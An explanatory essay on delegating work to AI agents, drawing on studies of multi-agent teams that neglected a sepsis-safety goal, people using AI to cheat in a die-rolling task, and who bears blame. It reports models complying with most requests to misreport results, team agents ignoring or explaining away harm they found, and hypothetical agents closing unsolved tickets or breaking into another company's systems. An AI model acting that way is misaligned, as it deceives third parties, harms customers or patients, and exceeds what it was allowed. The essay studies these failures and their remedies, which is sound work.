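Several subordinates can understand the principal and still fail together. Before Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his commanders great freedom. He said he could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map, give him a target and a line of advance, and tell him to get there in 48 hours. The commander was to keep reporting his progress but not ask for more men, arms or vehicles. On one occasion a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that, without a strong controlling hand, the army's capacity for misadventure was "limitless".

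The brigades knew where they were going and why, but nobody had told them how their tasks fitted together. Dayan had given up most of the means he could have used to tell them during the battle.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish failures of control, in which an agent does not act as its own principal would want, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents do not do well together. Either can happen because the parties want different things or because they lack the necessary ability.

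In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the seafront. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. Assume that each car wants exactly what its passenger wants:

| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the seafront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the motorway | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
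| First car takes the seafront | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the total is 6 points. If they took different roads, the total would be 8, and by taking turns on the motorway they could average 4 each instead of 3. Both passengers have perfect control of their cars and still do worse than they could. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such games can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is fully capable and shares its own principal's preferences.

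Dayan's brigades weren't competing like this, since they were all fighting for the same army. A shared goal removes the conflict but doesn't settle who does what. Suppose the company needs one subagent to write safety warnings and another to trace parcels. If each picks a job at random, they will pick the same one half the time. The orchestrator can prevent this by assigning the jobs, but then each subagent may attend only to its own.

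### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a safety goal when a manager agent divides up the work. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

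The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. Treating those 27 alone would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,080.

Teams usually lost more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behavior as a single agent is therefore a poor guide to the behavior of a team of its copies,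 and a good result on one task doesn't carry over to another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to explain it away, ignore it or leave it to someone else. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

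Each programmer's behaviour was reasonable on its own. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disagreed would cause other problems. The principal also contributed by setting two incompatible goals without ranking them, but this can't explain the gap, because the single agent had the same instructions and usually chose a safer compromise.

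Several natural remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models, and having agents review each other's work did little, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap either.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished system met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager agent also wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system in a document shared with everyone. On the news task, this combination brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. A similar combination also worked best in a test where teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

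The document alone made only a modest difference, and it did not make agents more likely to test the program or find faults. This qualifies the two-levels rule. Knowing the purpose of the whole seems to make agents more cautious in their own part, but someone still needs the job of checking the whole and the authority to fix it. In the support manager's case, one subagent should look for customers whose tickets are closed but whose problems aren't solved, and it should be able to reopen any ticket.

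Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the ranking of remedies may differ for others.

### When a vague goal suits the principal

In the cases so far, the principal wanted a good result and the chain failed to deliver it. A principal may also want something they would rather not ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die. Participants watched ten rolls in private and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, while always reporting a 6 earned 60.

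Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a machine, in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each result ("if the roll is 1, report..."), choose one of three sets of example data to train the machine, or set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The table gives the approximate share who were fully honest, which was almost the same in two experiments with about 1,400 people in total:

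| How participants reported | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | 75% |
| By choosing training data | 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's discomfort with cheating, since they like to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Misreporting the rolls was the only way to make more profit in this task, but participants who used the dial never had to say so. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to the four conditions, so the differences can't come from dishonest people choosing the vaguer methods.

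The lowest figure comes from the dial and doesn't apply to every stated goal. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, much as with the rules, and they were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. A support manager who explains the intent in a paragraph is more like these participants, while one who sets only a target for closed tickets is closer to those using the dial, because the target rewards dismissing customers without anyone having to order it.

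The bigger difference was in how often the subordinates complied. People acting as agents carried out requests for full cheating only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. In a second task, participants could under-report their income to avoid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied less often there, but still about 60 per cent of the time. A human subordinate's conscience is one check on a principal, and delegating to these models mostly removed that check.

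Köbis and colleagues then added three kinds of warning to the models' instructions: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reports of die rolls are dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting under any circumstances. Warnings generally reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective was the explicit prohibition, placed at the end of the user's message. This is inconvenient because somebody has to write a separate prohibition for every task. A principal who hopes for cheating has no reason to write one, so the company that provides the agent would have to add it.

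All four models are old by late 2026, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current agents. The results for principals should stay valid longer, since they depend on human behaviour.

### Who is answerable when only a goal was stated

Suppose a manager asked for an empty queue, an orchestrator passed this on as a target for closed tickets, and a subagent closed 400 tickets from customers who were still waiting. Nobody ordered the subagent to close those tickets, and the agents can't pay compensation.

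One view is that whoever set the goal should answer for the result. In 2017, after its main domestic rival went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed a sharp rise in fares on its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. Lufthansa had chosen the system and profited from it.

People may not judge principals this way in practice. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 participants solve puzzles that determined another person's payment. Participants could use their own answers or delegate to a person or a machine of equal ability. The people affected could then raise or lower the decision-maker's payment by up to €4. After a failure, those who had relied on their own work received an average bonus of €0.85, and those who had delegated to a machine received €1.30. Delegating to a person made no significant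 difference. This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to a person does, because the result for machines was only just significant and the study did not directly test whether the two effects differed.

One worry about delegation is that too much blame falls on the nearest human. Madeleine Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for accidents they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An example is an employee who has formal authority over an agent's payments but no time to review them. Others think that responsibility can be spread so widely among designers, operators and machines that it is hard to hold anyone to account.

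These views conflict less when compensation is separated from blame. Customers should be able to claim compensation from the company, whoever was at fault, because they dealt with the company and can't investigate its chain of agents. The company can then recover the money from a supplier whose orchestrator dropped a written rule. Blame should depend on what each person knew and could have changed. The manager deserves more blame than an employee who had no time to read the tickets, because the manager chose the target and could have asked for a check on unsolved problems.

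The manager shouldn't be excused for never having mentioned closing unsolved tickets. If stating less reduced a principal's responsibility, principals would have a reason to be vague, and the die experiment suggests that many would take advantage of it. A fairer test is whether a reasonable person would have expected the goal to lead to that method. A target for closed tickets predictably leads to tickets being closed too early. An agent breaking into the courier's computers to find missing parcels is much less predictable, so the developer that trained and released the agent should bear more of the responsibility in that case. That division will change as such incidents become better known, because a manager who has read about agents breaking into other companies' systems can no longer call it unforeseeable.
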